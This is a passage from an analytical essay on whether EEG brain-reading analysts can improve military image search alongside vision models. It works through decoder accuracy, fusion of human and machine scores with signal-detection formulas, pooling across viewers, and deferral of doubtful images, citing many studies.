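|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in clear pictures | 200 milliseconds per picture | Usually not |
| Naming objects under unfamiliar distortions | 2.5 seconds per picture | No: the best models are level or ahead |
| Naming objects in heavily blurred pictures | 200 milliseconds per picture | Often |
| Reading the basic elements of graphs | Nine kinds of judgement | Not on average |
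| Recognising AI-generated portraits | Young adults | Not since July 2026 |
| Matching materials to a reference sample | Three matching tasks | Yes |
| Counting, tracing and comparing across a picture | As long as they like | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Responding quickly | Any | No, compared with a real-time detector |
| Learning a new target from few examples, using context, deciding what is relevant | None of these experiments isolates the skill | Untested |
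| Finding small targets in aerial, night or camouflaged scenes | None of these experiments uses such a search | Untested |

For military search, the last row matters most. In most of the distortion experiments, the task was to name one large object in the middle of a picture. A detector has to find a small object somewhere in a large scene without raising too many false alarms, and a model can be good at the first task and poor at the second. So neither the models' success with distorted pictures nor people's success at following ropes establishes whether a model would beat an analyst at finding missile sites. Later sections cover experiments with vehicles at night and with camouflaged objects, which come closer to military conditions.

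### Whether the human lead is temporary

A critic of hybrids could accept that every human lead in the table is real but object that none will last. Results on distorted pictures support this objection. People led machines on nearly every distortion in 2018, on five of 17 sets of pictures in 2021, and on almost none of the new distortions in 2025.

Some human leads have disappeared much faster. In the portrait study, none of the 14 models tested in June 2026 beat the average young adult. About four weeks later the researchers added five newly released models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both did. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so a system that passes only doubtful cases to a person may miss errors. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the line-tracing questions in *HumanSightBench*, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 84%. Part of that jump could come from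 the screening of questions, because Su and colleagues discarded those that models found easy, which would lower the scores of any model they used for the screening. Scores on the counting questions rose less, from 10.7% to 27.5%.

DARPA took about four years to develop its threat-warning system. If machines can catch up with human perception in a month, a human advantage is a weak reason to start such a long project.

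Defenders of hybrids can reply that adversaries and new environments will keep producing cases that no model has trained on. An army can repaint its vehicles or move them to terrain that the training images didn't cover. Such changes can cause severe errors, as they did for the network that failed when one kind of noise replaced another. An opponent can also make small alterations to a picture, calculated to mislead a network, that cause it to fail where a person would not. Engineers can train networks to resist these alterations, but Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that networks with more of this training did worse on ordinary distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

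The reply is weaker than it was in 2018, because unfamiliarity alone no longer guarantees people an advantage. Li and colleagues tried to make pictures that would be new to every model, and the best models still matched or beat the best people. But they didn't design the pictures to fool a particular model, as an enemy would. An enemy can also exploit weaknesses in human vision, as armies have long done with camouflage.

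The reply also depends on people adapting to a new situation sooner than engineers can retrain a model. When Li and colleagues trained one model further on about 336,000 pictures with their new distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics. But an army that meets a new kind of decoy won't have 336,000 pictures of it. Until it has enough, an analyst may well detect the decoys better than the model, and engineers can use her answers to label the pictures they need for retraining.

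This gives an army a reason to keep skilled analysts available, especially when conditions change. It is a weaker reason to build a system that permanently relies on them seeing better than the machine, because its designers would have to compare the analysts with the model again after every retraining, on the images the system has to search.

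## What is lost when perception is read from the brain

An analyst who recognises a new kind of decoy before any model does will help a brain-reading system only if the decoder picks up her recognition. Suppose that she notices 95% of targets. Suppose also that the decoder performs like the one in the worked example earlier, flagging 75% of the targets she notices and 12.5% of everything she passes over. The system then finds

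0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.125 ≈ 0.72

or 72% of the targets. If she noticed every single one, it would still find only 75%. A system that relies on the brain signal can therefore be much less accurate than the person wearing the cap.

Published accuracy figures rarely separate the viewer's errors from the decoder's. Researchers compare the decoder's output with what each picture contained, but they often have no record of what the viewer noticed, so a lapse by the viewer and a misreading by the decoder count as the same error.

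### One weak response

Ma and colleagues also ran a vision model on the faces their viewers saw, so its results can be compared with those of the brain decoders. They used CLIP, the image-and-text model from the previous section, with no training for the task. It separated men from women with an AUC of 0.997, and old faces from young ones, the hardest distinction, with 0.82. The best brain decoder, trained on other viewers and then tuned to the individual viewer, reached 0.82 to 0.86 when viewers looked for men or women and 0.73 to 0.75 when they looked for old or young faces. CLIP also did better than the decoder on hair colour and smiles.

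The researchers had sorted the faces by appearance, and viewers had half a second for each, so people who answered deliberately would presumably have agreed with most of the labels. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur after the viewer has seen the face.

Pooling viewers' responses shows roughly how much of the error is random. When Ma and colleagues combined the responses of all 30 viewers to each face, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.95. This corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 1.05 to 2.4, a factor of 2.3. Averaging 30 responses with independent errors would have multiplied d′ by √30, or about 5.5. Majority voting explains some of the shortfall, since it discards the strength of each response, but some faces were probably also ambiguous to most viewers.

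Zheng and colleagues had viewers look for people in street scenes, and simulating groups of five raised the AUC from 0.91 to above 0.99. This is consistent with the viewers' errors being independent. For clear targets, then, much of the loss is random noise that more viewers can remove. But analysts who all watch the same pictures can't search different areas at the same time.

Decoders do worse when they must also identify the kind of target. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, showed 43 people aerial photographs at ten a second. Each task had two kinds of target, such as harbours and car parks, or civil and other aircraft. With three possible answers (either kind of target, or neither), guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33%. Their EEG decoder scored 64–69%, depending on the task. Adding pupil size and gaze direction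 from an eye tracker raised this to 69–74%.

Based on those figures, in a run of 100 pictures with six targets, the combined system would put about four of the six in the right category and mistake 9 to 12 of the other pictures for targets. The viewers also kept their heads steady on a chin rest, which would be impractical for a soldier on watch.

### Overlapping responses and wandering attention

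When faces appear at two a second, the brain's response to one overlaps with its response to the next. Ma and colleagues tested how this affected a simple linear decoder. Its AUC was 0.72 when it used the EEG up to 900 milliseconds after each face appeared, which includes the first 400 milliseconds of the response to the next face. The AUC fell to 0.66 when they ended the window before the next face appeared, and to 0.60 when they also kept only faces that came between two non-targets and tested the decoder on a separate block of pictures.

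These lower figures are pessimistic because the P300 in their recordings lasted until about 600 milliseconds, so the shorter window cut off part of the real response, and the last test discarded about half the pictures. Even so, a decoder's score can evidently depend on the neighbouring pictures as well as the one it is supposed to classify. At ten pictures a second, the responses overlap much more. Zheng and colleagues also found that the flashing drives a steady ten-hertz rhythm in the EEG, strongest at the back of the head, whether or not there is a target.

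Lapses of attention are harder to measure. If a picture evokes no P300, it may have contained no target, or the viewer may have stopped paying attention. Zheng and colleagues had their viewers press a key for each target, partly to keep them concentrating, and at the end of each run showed them any targets they had missed. A system without a key press loses both this aid to concentration and this check on attention. Its designers could mix in known targets to see whether the viewer still responds, but that would give her more pictures to look at.

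Lian, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm*, suspect that some of their 18 viewers missed targets because of the speed of the presentation and growing fatigue. Each viewer watched 15,000 digits, which took nearly an hour and a half without breaks. The researchers did not measure the effect of fatigue separately, so their results don't show how an analyst would perform at the end of a shift.

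### Faint and small targets

Lian and colleagues mainly studied visibility. They showed the digits on a black background at five levels of brightness, from pure white to a barely visible grey, and asked viewers to react mentally to one of the ten digits. Accuracy, which seems to mean how often the decoder picked the right digit out of ten (10% by guessing), fell only from 80% to 75%. The P300 changed significantly only at the faintest level, where its average peak fell from 8.9 to 7.8 microvolts and came about 60 milliseconds later.

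So a decoder can handle a dim target almost as well as a bright one, as long as the viewer can still see it. But a digit on a black background is easy to find. The viewers also gave no other response, so we can't tell whether the extra errors came from digits they didn't see.

Small targets in real scenes seem harder to decode. In *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 20 students infrared photographs that contained a small aircraft, vehicle, animal or person, at five pictures a second. Their decoder was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% on older recordings, apparently from the San Diego team's airplane search. The infrared test seems to have used equal numbers of targets and non-targets, in which case guessing would score 50%.

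The two sets of recordings differ in other ways, including the number of electrodes, so the infrared pictures may not account for the whole gap. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. People take varying amounts of time to find a small, dim target, so the brain's response no longer comes at a predictable moment. Regular timing is supposed to be the brain signal's main advantage over a key press, and this advantage may be smallest in the scenes where an army would most want help.

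### Differences between people and between days

Accuracy in the infrared experiment ranged from 74% for one student to 88% for another. An organisation could test its analysts and choose those whose responses are easiest to decode. However, these may not be its best analysts, since a person with excellent eyesight and judgment can still produce a signal that is hard to read.

The same person's signal also changes over time. Zheng and colleagues recorded their 14 viewers twice, about 23 days apart, and used the recordings to test the two-step decoder of Sajda and colleagues. The decoder had an AUC of 0.90 when it was trained and tested on the same day, but 0.67 when it was trained on the first session and tested on the second. If its scores for targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, a decoder set to catch three quarters of the targets would wrongly flag 13% of non-targets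 on the same day and 52% in the later session.

Better processing recovered most of this loss. Zheng and colleagues combined the signals from the 62 electrodes into components, ordered by how clearly they showed the response to targets. In one viewer's recordings, the first two components looked almost the same on both days, while the ninth and later ones had changed a lot. Keeping the first 21 raised the AUC to 0.86, which corresponds to about 20% false alarms at the same setting. They chose 21 because it worked best on these recordings, so the method would probably be slightly less accurate with new viewers.

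Calibration, which used to take a long session for each viewer, is now the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. In the study of faces, the decoder trained only on other people reached an average AUC of 0.77 without calibration, and tuning it to the viewer raised that to 0.81. Lian and colleagues cut the electrodes from 62 to six, and one of their two decoders lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at the faintest level. But they chose the six separately for each viewer, which requires recording from all 62 first.

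Fitting an EEG cap still takes time. In *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking*, Sharma, Martínez Martínez and colleagues (2024) needed about 20 minutes to prepare each person for a 20-channel system with gel.

### What the EEG adds to a button press

All these decoders do much better than guessing, so some of the viewer's perception survives decoding. That may be enough for image triage. But a fair test would compare the EEG with what the same viewer could report by hand. The Columbia comparison mentioned earlier favoured the EEG, but other researchers have often collected both EEG and manual responses without publishing a comparison.

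Zheng and colleagues, for example, recorded both EEG and key presses but reported accuracy only for the EEG. Their rule for key presses still suggests that the EEG might reduce checking time. They counted a press as correct if it came within half a second of a target, so each press could refer to any of about five pictures. Four presses in a run of 100 pictures would therefore leave up to 20 to check, whereas the system picked out nine from the EEG. At a second per picture, that would save up to 11 seconds of checking for every ten seconds of viewing. The saving is substantial if the nine pictures include as many targets as the 20 would, but Zheng and colleagues did not report how many targets the nine included.

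Reading the EEG is not clearly faster than waiting for a button press. In *The response relevance of visual stimuli modulates the P3 component*, people responded to clearly visible stimuli in 451 to 506 milliseconds on average, depending on the condition, and were right about 99% of the time. Their task was simpler than searching a rapid stream. But the decoder of Zheng and colleagues needs 500 milliseconds of EEG, and the P300 in the digit experiment peaked at 582 milliseconds even for the brightest digits. At these response speeds, many button presses would take longer than half a second, so a comparison with a half-second limit would be biased against them.

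Sharma and colleagues tested how well EEG works alongside gaze tracking. Thirty-six people searched realistic scenes for a tool in a cluttered workshop or an icon on a computer desktop. They looked wherever they liked and clicked on the target when they found it. A program tried to distinguish their first look at the target from their earlier looks at other things. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 72.5% of the time using EEG and 70.8% using how long each look lasted. Using both, it was right 78.9% of the time, or 83.6% when it had trained on other people's data, which gave it many more examples.

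The EEG added information that gaze alone did not provide. But an eye tracker, which needs no cap, did almost as well as the EEG, and on desktop scenes it sometimes did better. The participants also clicked on the target, which told the computer where it was, so in a search like this the EEG could only save the short time between finding the target and clicking.

### Whether the viewer noticed the target

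A viewer can press a button only for a target she has noticed, so the EEG would add most if it also revealed targets she had missed. DARPA claimed in its 2012 release on the threat-warning system that the brain can detect something unusual and produce a P300 even when the person is not consciously aware of it.

*Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated* argues for a similar view. If people can report the one target in a rapid stream 85% of the time, their visual systems must be checking at least 85% of the items against what they are looking for. Yet they can report few, if any, of the other items afterwards, so most of the checking must happen below awareness. This is a good argument that people *search* unconsciously, but it doesn't show that they *find* targets unconsciously, since the target is the one item they usually can report. The argument also treats anything that people can't report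 at the end of the stream as subliminal, although they may have seen it and forgotten it.

Dias and Parra (2011) had already looked for EEG evidence of subconscious detection in rapid image streams and found none. Parra had helped to build Columbia's first image-search system, so the objection came from within the field. But EEG is so noisy that failing to find an effect can't prove that the effect doesn't exist.

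The best evidence for DARPA's claim is probably the San Diego experiment, in which the decoder could detect airplanes in bursts that viewers had reported as empty. But some viewers may have noticed an airplane and forgotten it before they answered, or felt too unsure to say yes.

Brouwer, Hogervorst and colleagues (2017) deliberately caused failures of this kind in *EEG and Eye Tracking Signatures of Target Encoding during Structured Visual Search*. People looked at 15 locations one after another and then indicated which had contained targets. While looking, they also did a listening task, which was meant to stop them from memorising some targets. A person could look straight at a target, recognise it and still leave it out of her report.

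What is lost depends largely on what the P300 represents. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* describes an experiment in which a masking image followed a target image after 50 milliseconds. At this interval, people sometimes saw the target and sometimes did not, although the images were the same. Nine people reported both outcomes often enough to compare. Their EEG for seen and unseen targets was identical at first and diverged from about 300 milliseconds, and the P300 was the only component that differed significantly. Pitts et al. (2014) note that researchers have interpreted the P300 as support for global workspace theory, which holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

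Other evidence suggests that the P300 comes after awareness or reflects the task. Shafto and Pitts (2015) describe an experiment with shapes that were irrelevant to people's task. When people consciously perceived the shapes, the EEG showed a negative signal before the later, task-related activity. This signal is an alternative to the P300 as a possible marker of awareness. In the button-press experiment above, the P300 depended on whether a stimulus mattered for the response, even though people rated it equally visible in both conditions.

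This dispute matters less for image search, because a target is always relevant to the viewer's task. If the P300 either marks awareness or follows it, a viewer who produces one has noticed the target. An unnoticed target could evoke a P300 only if the response reflects the task without requiring awareness. The difference between seen and unseen targets in the masking experiment is evidence against this.

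But decoders also use EEG from before the P300. In that experiment, this earlier EEG was the same whether or not people saw the target, so a decoder might detect a target that the person didn't see. People do take in some information about things they report not seeing. In *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, people who said they had not seen where a line appeared could still correctly guess which of eight positions it was in more often than expected by chance. Asking people to guess can therefore recover some of this information without electrodes.

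A brain signal that comes before a person can respond also doesn't necessarily come before she is aware of what she saw. In the masking experiment, the EEG for seen and unseen targets diverged at about 300 milliseconds, while the average button press in the other experiment took at least 450. A decoder that read the signal between those times could respond before the viewer pressed the button, but she might already have seen the target.

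An experimenter could stop the stream immediately after a target, ask the viewer whether she saw it, and have her guess whether there was one if she says no. The decoder would reveal something new only if it separated the targets she reported not seeing from non-targets better than her guesses did.

If detection is conscious, as most of this evidence suggests, the main advantage of EEG over a button press is timing. The viewer doesn't have to respond to each target, and the system can identify more precisely which picture she reacted to. She could also confirm what she had seen if asked soon enough. If detection is unconscious, EEG could find targets that she would never have reported, but she couldn't confirm them, so someone would have to look at the picture again to check whether the decoder was right.

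## When two combined judgements beat the better one

A decoder that misses a quarter of the targets can still improve a hybrid system if it catches some that the vision program misses. Premise 3 requires the person and machine together to outperform the better of the two alone. Designers can try to achieve this through fusion, which combines the person's score and the machine's score for every image. Fusion's success depends on how good each score is and how often both are wrong on the same images.

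### How two scores combine

Suppose that two detectors score every image, and that each one's scores for targets and for non-targets follow bell curves of equal width. Let *d*₁ be the sensitivity of the better detector, *d*₂ that of the weaker one, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If ρ is positive, an image that scores too high with the first detector will tend to score too high with the second as well. The best weighted sum of the two scores has a sensitivity *d′*, where

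*d′*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2ρ*d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Sorkin and Dai (1993) show in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* that an ideal group's performance depends on the number of observers, their individual sensitivities and the correlation between their observations.

The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

*d′*² = *d*₁² + (*d*₂ − ρ*d*₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

Part of the weaker detector's score repeats information in the better detector's score. Subtracting that part leaves a new score whose errors are independent of the better detector's. On this new score, targets and non-targets are *d*₂ − ρ*d*₁ apart, and the standard deviation of the noise falls to √(1 − ρ²). Squared sensitivities add when errors are independent, so the second term is the new score's squared sensitivity.

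If ρ equals *d*₂/*d*₁, the second term is zero and the weaker detector adds nothing. For example, two detectors with sensitivities of 2 and 1 have a combined sensitivity of √5, or about 2.24, if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the combined sensitivity is 2, the same as the better detector alone. So premise 3 can hold even where premise 1 fails, as long as the person's errors differ enough from the machine's.

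When the correlation rises above *d*₂/*d*₁, the second term grows again, and the best combination subtracts the weaker score. For example, if glare raises both scores and the weaker detector hardly responds to targets, its score mostly measures glare, and the system can use it to correct the better score. This works only if the designers know the correlation accurately.

Negative correlation is better than no correlation. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013), in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, proved that when predictors of disease are normally distributed, uncorrelated ones are often not the best choice, and useful ones with a negative correlation do better. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a similar advantage when a person is unsure how good the machine's information is. If the machine's errors correlate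 negatively with her own, she can choose a strategy that guarantees an improvement.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for a stricter limit in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, where two equally accurate judges can gain from combining only if their error correlation is below a threshold roughly equal to their accuracy. By this rule, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.80, would gain nothing. But the threshold is an approximation for judges who do little better than chance. By the formula above, two equally good detectors always gain something unless ρ is 1, although these radiologists would gain about one percentage point at most.

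The second term is a square, so it can't be negative, and the best combination is never worse than the better detector. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a person who makes the best possible use of a machine's advice. Yet in most experiments, as a later section explains, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. So even when both scores contain useful information, someone still has to weight them well.

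### Finding vehicles at night

*Dynamic probability integration for electroencephalography-based rapid serial visual presentation performance enhancement* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested the fusion of human and machine judgements on night-time pictures, a quarter of which contained vehicles. Nine people in their early twenties viewed 1,500 pictures at five a second. A decoder scored the EEG response to each picture, and a vision model, YOLO v3, scored the picture itself.

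The researchers converted each score into support for three options: target, non-target and uncertain. The better a source had done on a separate set of pictures, the less of its support they put under "uncertain", which gave that source more influence. They then merged the support from the two sources with a standard rule for combining evidence.

The average AUC was 0.818 for the EEG, 0.867 for the vision model and 0.912 for the two together. The combined system found 81% of the targets, compared with 72% for the EEG and 67% for the model. It wrongly flagged 12% of non-targets, compared with 13% for the model.

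We can check this gain against the formula. Under its assumptions, AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The two AUCs then correspond to sensitivities of 1.28 and 1.57. If the errors were independent, the combined sensitivity would be

√(1.28² + 1.57²) ≈ 2.03

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.924. This is arithmetic under the stated assumptions, not a result from the experiment, and *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* shows that the best possible combination can depart from such predictions when the noise isn't normal. Still, the reported 0.912 is close. An error correlation of only 0.13 would explain the difference, and so would slightly imperfect weights.

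The same arithmetic fits Sharma and colleagues' experiment with EEG and gaze. If the two signals' errors were independent, combining them would give an accuracy of about 79.1%, very close to the 78.9% the researchers reported.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. For two of the nine participants in the night experiment, the vision model alone had a higher AUC than the combination: 0.857 against 0.852 for one, and 0.916 against 0.905 for the other. Their EEG was among the hardest to decode, with AUCs of about 0.75. For two others, the EEG outperformed the vision model. In two cases the combination reached about 0.967, well above the 0.947 expected if errors were independent. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the vision model's own AUC ranged from 0.843 to 0.916 across the nine sets of results even though it did not depend on who was watching.

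The size of the gain also depended on the fusion method. Cui and colleagues tried two existing methods on the same scores, and these reached AUCs of 0.897 and 0.882. With the weaker one, adding the EEG raised the model's AUC by only 0.015, a third of the gain from their own method.

These results are good evidence that decoded EEG can improve a vision model. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because the experiment doesn't show how well the people did by themselves. Participants recorded targets with key presses, but the table of results doesn't include their accuracy. If the key presses were more accurate than the decoded EEG, combining them with the model might have worked better, and it wouldn't have required electrodes.

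The vision model was also a fairly weak baseline. The researchers had trained it on 2,000 images of vehicles, half of them taken in daylight. An army that wanted to find vehicles at night could train a model on far more night-time images before considering EEG for its analysts.

### The same brain signal with a stronger machine

Suppose a better model reached an AUC of 0.99 on the same pictures, while the EEG stayed at 0.818. The model's sensitivity would be 3.29. If the errors were independent, adding the EEG would give a combined sensitivity of 3.53 and an AUC of about 0.994. The table gives the combined AUC for other correlations between the errors, again calculated under the formula's assumptions.

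| Correlation between errors | EEG plus a machine at 0.867 | EEG plus a machine at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.957 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.924 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| 0.3 | 0.897 | 0.990 |

The EEG stops helping when the correlation reaches 0.82 for the weaker machine and 0.39 for the stronger one. The correlation might also rise as machines improve, if the images they still get wrong are those in which haze or darkness leaves little for anyone to see.

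Weighting also matters more when the machine is stronger. Averaging the two scores, each measured in units of its own noise, would lose almost no accuracy with the weaker machine. With the stronger one, the AUC would be 0.989, slightly below the machine's own 0.99. A system designed when person and machine were about equally good could therefore start to perform worse than the machine alone after an upgrade to the vision model, unless its designers also changed the weights.

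Even a small increase, from 0.99 to 0.994, could matter in a large search. If the system must catch 90% of the targets, the stronger machine alone would raise about 2.2 false alarms per 100 non-targets, and adding the EEG would reduce this to 1.2. If the system is instead limited to one false alarm per 100 non-targets, adding the EEG would raise the share of targets found from 83% to 89%. These figures depend on the extreme ends of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to fit the model.

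However, a person has to view every image to get this benefit. Viewing 100 images at five a second takes 20 seconds and, with the stronger machine, removes about one false alarm. An analyst who can dismiss a false alarm in less than 20 seconds would save time by letting the machine search alone and then checking what it flags. With the weaker machine, the same 20 seconds of viewing would reduce the false alarms from about 39 to 23, so fusion would save time if checking each one took more than about 1.3 seconds.

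Improving the machine weakens the case for fusion even if the person's errors remain independent. The brain signal still adds information, but other uses of the analyst's time become more valuable. The case for fusion is strongest when missing a target would be so serious that a few extra percentage points justify hours of viewing.

### Joining the signals inside one network

Fusion methods like the one in the night experiment combine two finished scores, after each program has reduced its input to a single number. In *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, Manor, Mishali and Geva (2016) combined the signals earlier. One branch of their network extracted features from the EEG, another extracted features from the picture, and a final layer used both sets to classify the image. They trained all the parts together so that each branch could learn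 features that were useful alongside the other's.

Two students with experience of aerial photographs looked for buildings in satellite tiles shown at five or ten a second. A network that used both the pictures and the students' EEG reached an average balanced accuracy of 85.1%, about four percentage points higher than a network that used only the pictures and nine higher than one that used only the EEG. A version that combined separate decisions from a picture branch and an EEG branch scored 82.0%, so most of the benefit of the EEG came from combining the signals before either branch had reached a decision.

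This suggests that predictions based on two final scores can underestimate what fusion could achieve. A joint network might, for example, learn to give the EEG more weight when the picture has little contrast. But the experiment had only two participants, and the researchers shrank each tile from 400 × 400 to 50 × 50 pixels before giving it to the network's picture branch, which therefore received one sixty-fourth of the pixels that the students saw. Some of the information in the EEG may have been detail that the shrinking removed.

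Repetition among the tiles may also have helped the picture branch. Neighbouring tiles overlapped by half, and the same tile could appear up to four times in a session. Manor and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so some of the test pictures may also have been in the training data. The picture branch beat the EEG branch in 11 of the 12 sessions, and the researchers suspected that the pictures had been too easy for it.

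They also built a version for searches where nobody knows what the targets will look like. Its picture branch learned only from non-targets, by compressing and reconstructing them, so it could represent ordinary terrain without learning what a building looks like. The EEG then supplied most of the information about what counted as a target. This version scored 80.7%, four points higher than the EEG alone and about the same as the picture network trained on buildings. This may be the more promising result for a military search, because an analyst can react to an unfamiliar object before anyone has collected pictures of it. However, the final layer still learned from target images, and all the targets were structures such as buildings and roads. The researchers would need to test the system on a new kind of target to show that it can find one.

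### Why several viewers help

A group of viewers can reduce errors in the same way as a person and a machine. If *m* viewers are equally sensitive and every pair has the same error correlation ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the sensitivity of one viewer by

√(*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ))

Together, five viewers with independent errors are 2.24 times as sensitive as one. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the group is only 1.67 times as sensitive, and adding more viewers could not raise that above 2.24.

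People can also pool what they see by talking. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, 22 pairs looked for changes in pictures. Individuals detected 53% of the changes and pairs detected 70%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The pairs were also more sensitive than their better members. But if the two members' misses had been independent, at least one would have noticed about 78% of the changes, so either they tended to miss the same ones or they talked each other out of some correct answers. In one experiment in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, however, three pairs did worse than their better member, while four did at least as well.

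Brain-reading systems can pool several people's responses without any discussion between them. Si and colleagues combined the EEG of the 14 people whom Zheng and colleagues had recorded looking for pedestrians. In the first session, single viewers averaged an AUC of 0.868, while random pairs reached 0.926 and all 14 viewers together reached 0.985. Pooling also compensated for changes in the signal between days. With a decoder trained on the first session and tested on the second, single viewers averaged 0.785, but the whole group reached 0.982.

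Having fourteen analysts watch the same pictures would be very expensive, so the researchers looked for good pairs. They scored potential partners on how clearly each person's EEG showed the response to targets and on how similar the two people's responses were. Similarity helps because the researchers averaged the EEG recordings themselves, so matching responses to a target reinforce each other. The useful difference between partners is in their background activity, which partly cancels out because it is unrelated.

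Pairs chosen this way had an average AUC of 0.970 in the first session. The comparison was with the average single viewer, not the better member of each pair, so it does not establish complementarity. In that session, the method made the same pairings as a simpler rule that gave each viewer the available partner with the highest AUC. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from pairing weak viewers with one excellent viewer. An organisation might do nearly as well by identifying that person and using only their judgements.

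### Weighting votes by confidence

A group can also vote. A simple majority counts every vote equally, even those of people who were guessing, and a pair that disagrees has to toss a coin. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* reports an experiment with ten observers in which researchers weighted each vote by the observer's response time, EEG features, or both. All three methods generally beat a simple majority, most clearly in groups with an even number of members, where ties are possible.

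In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli extended this idea to groups that included a neural network. Ten participants memorised a face and then saw pictures, each for 300 milliseconds, of two to eleven people walking indoors. After each picture, they clicked to say whether the person they had memorised was in it, and a quarter of the pictures did include that person. For each participant, the researchers trained a program to distinguish the EEG around correct clicks from that around wrong ones. The program then estimated the probability that a new answer was correct, and the researchers used this probability as the weight of that participant's vote.

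The network was trained on about three million faces and scored over 99% on a standard test. On these crowded pictures it was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the average participant. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because always answering "no" would have been right 75% of the time. The network raised almost no false alarms but found only 42% of the targets, while participants found 57% and raised many more false alarms. In balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pictures with and without the target, the network led by only about 70% to 67%.

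Weighting votes by EEG made groups of people more accurate than a simple majority at every size the researchers could test, from two to nine. Adding the network to a simple majority helped too, by more than ten percentage points for pairs but only two or three for the largest groups, where it had one vote among many. Groups that used both the EEG weights and the network were the most accurate, except that for pairs the EEG weights did not significantly improve accuracy once the network was included.

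The researchers compared these groups with the network, the average participant and other groups of the same size. But participants ranged from 52.8% to 92.4% correct, and two were more accurate than the network. A group is complementary in the sense of premise 3 only if it is more accurate than its best member, who in many of the groups was one of those two.

When people voted, larger groups found about the same share of the targets as one person did, evidently because some faces were hard for nearly everyone to spot. In 39% of the pictures that contained the target, more than half of the ten participants missed it. If each participant had missed 43% of the targets independently, this would have happened in only about 22% of those pictures. The hard faces may have been partly hidden or far from the centre of the picture. When the network joined as an additional member, the share of targets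 found increased with the size of the group.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) offers a general explanation for this kind of result. It models a strategy for combining people with a machine and varies how far their decisions agree. The hybrid can beat both the machine and a majority vote of people if people's decisions correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with the machine's. This can happen even when the machine is less accurate than a person. If people differ among themselves but agree with the machine, the hybrid cannot beat both at any level of accuracy.

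The weights in the face experiment favoured people, because the EEG program tended to assign them more confidence than the network's formula assigned to the network. When one person and the network disagreed, the combined decision therefore usually followed the person, although the network was right more often on average. Valeriani and Poli considered this ethically simpler but acknowledged that it might not be the most accurate option. Under the formula for two detectors, the weights should reflect how informative each score is, which means measuring person and network on the same scale.

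Using EEG to estimate a participant's confidence avoids some of the problems of using it to detect the target itself. A misreading can change the weight given to her answer but can't produce an answer she didn't give, and she knows what she answered. The method doesn't speed up decisions, because the program uses EEG recorded until half a second after the click. Its value depends on whether the EEG reveals something about confidence that the participant could not report herself. Participants did rate their own confidence, but Valeriani and Poli left those ratings out because an earlier analysis had found them less accurate than the EEG. Response time is a stronger alternative than these ratings, because people answer faster when they are sure, and a computer can time a click without electrodes.

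## Asking the brain only about doubtful images

Fusion requires an analyst to view every image. Under deferral, the machine decides the images it can classify with high confidence and passes only the rest to the analyst. The idea is much older than brain-reading systems; *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

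Yang and colleagues combined deferral with EEG to decide whether a picture contains a camouflaged object. Their program makes altered copies of each picture, and the vision model classifies every copy. The alterations don't affect whether an object is hidden, so a model that has found one should give much the same answer each time. If its answers vary, the program treats the picture as doubtful.

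The pictures the model is least certain about, for example a fifth of the total, go to a person wearing an EEG cap. She sees one picture a second, with at least three filler pictures between doubtful ones. A decoder classifies her brain's response to each doubtful picture, and its answer replaces the model's.

### How a weaker judge can help

Eight people took part. The EEG decoder had a balanced accuracy of 76.8% on its own task, below the vision model's 89.9%. Yet having the decoder take over the least certain 20% of the pictures raised the system's balanced accuracy to 92.8% and removed more than a quarter of the model's errors.

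This is possible because the system and the model alone give identical answers on every picture the model keeps. Any difference between them comes from the deferred pictures:

gain = *q* (*h* − *m*)

Here *q* is the share of pictures deferred, *h* is the accuracy of the decoded answers on those pictures, and *m* is the model's accuracy on the same pictures. A gain of 2.9 points from deferring a fifth of the pictures means the decoder was about 14 points more accurate than the model on that fifth. Their relative accuracy on the remaining pictures does not affect the gain. The formula is exact for plain accuracy, but for balanced accuracy it is exact only if the system defers targets and non-targets at the same rate.

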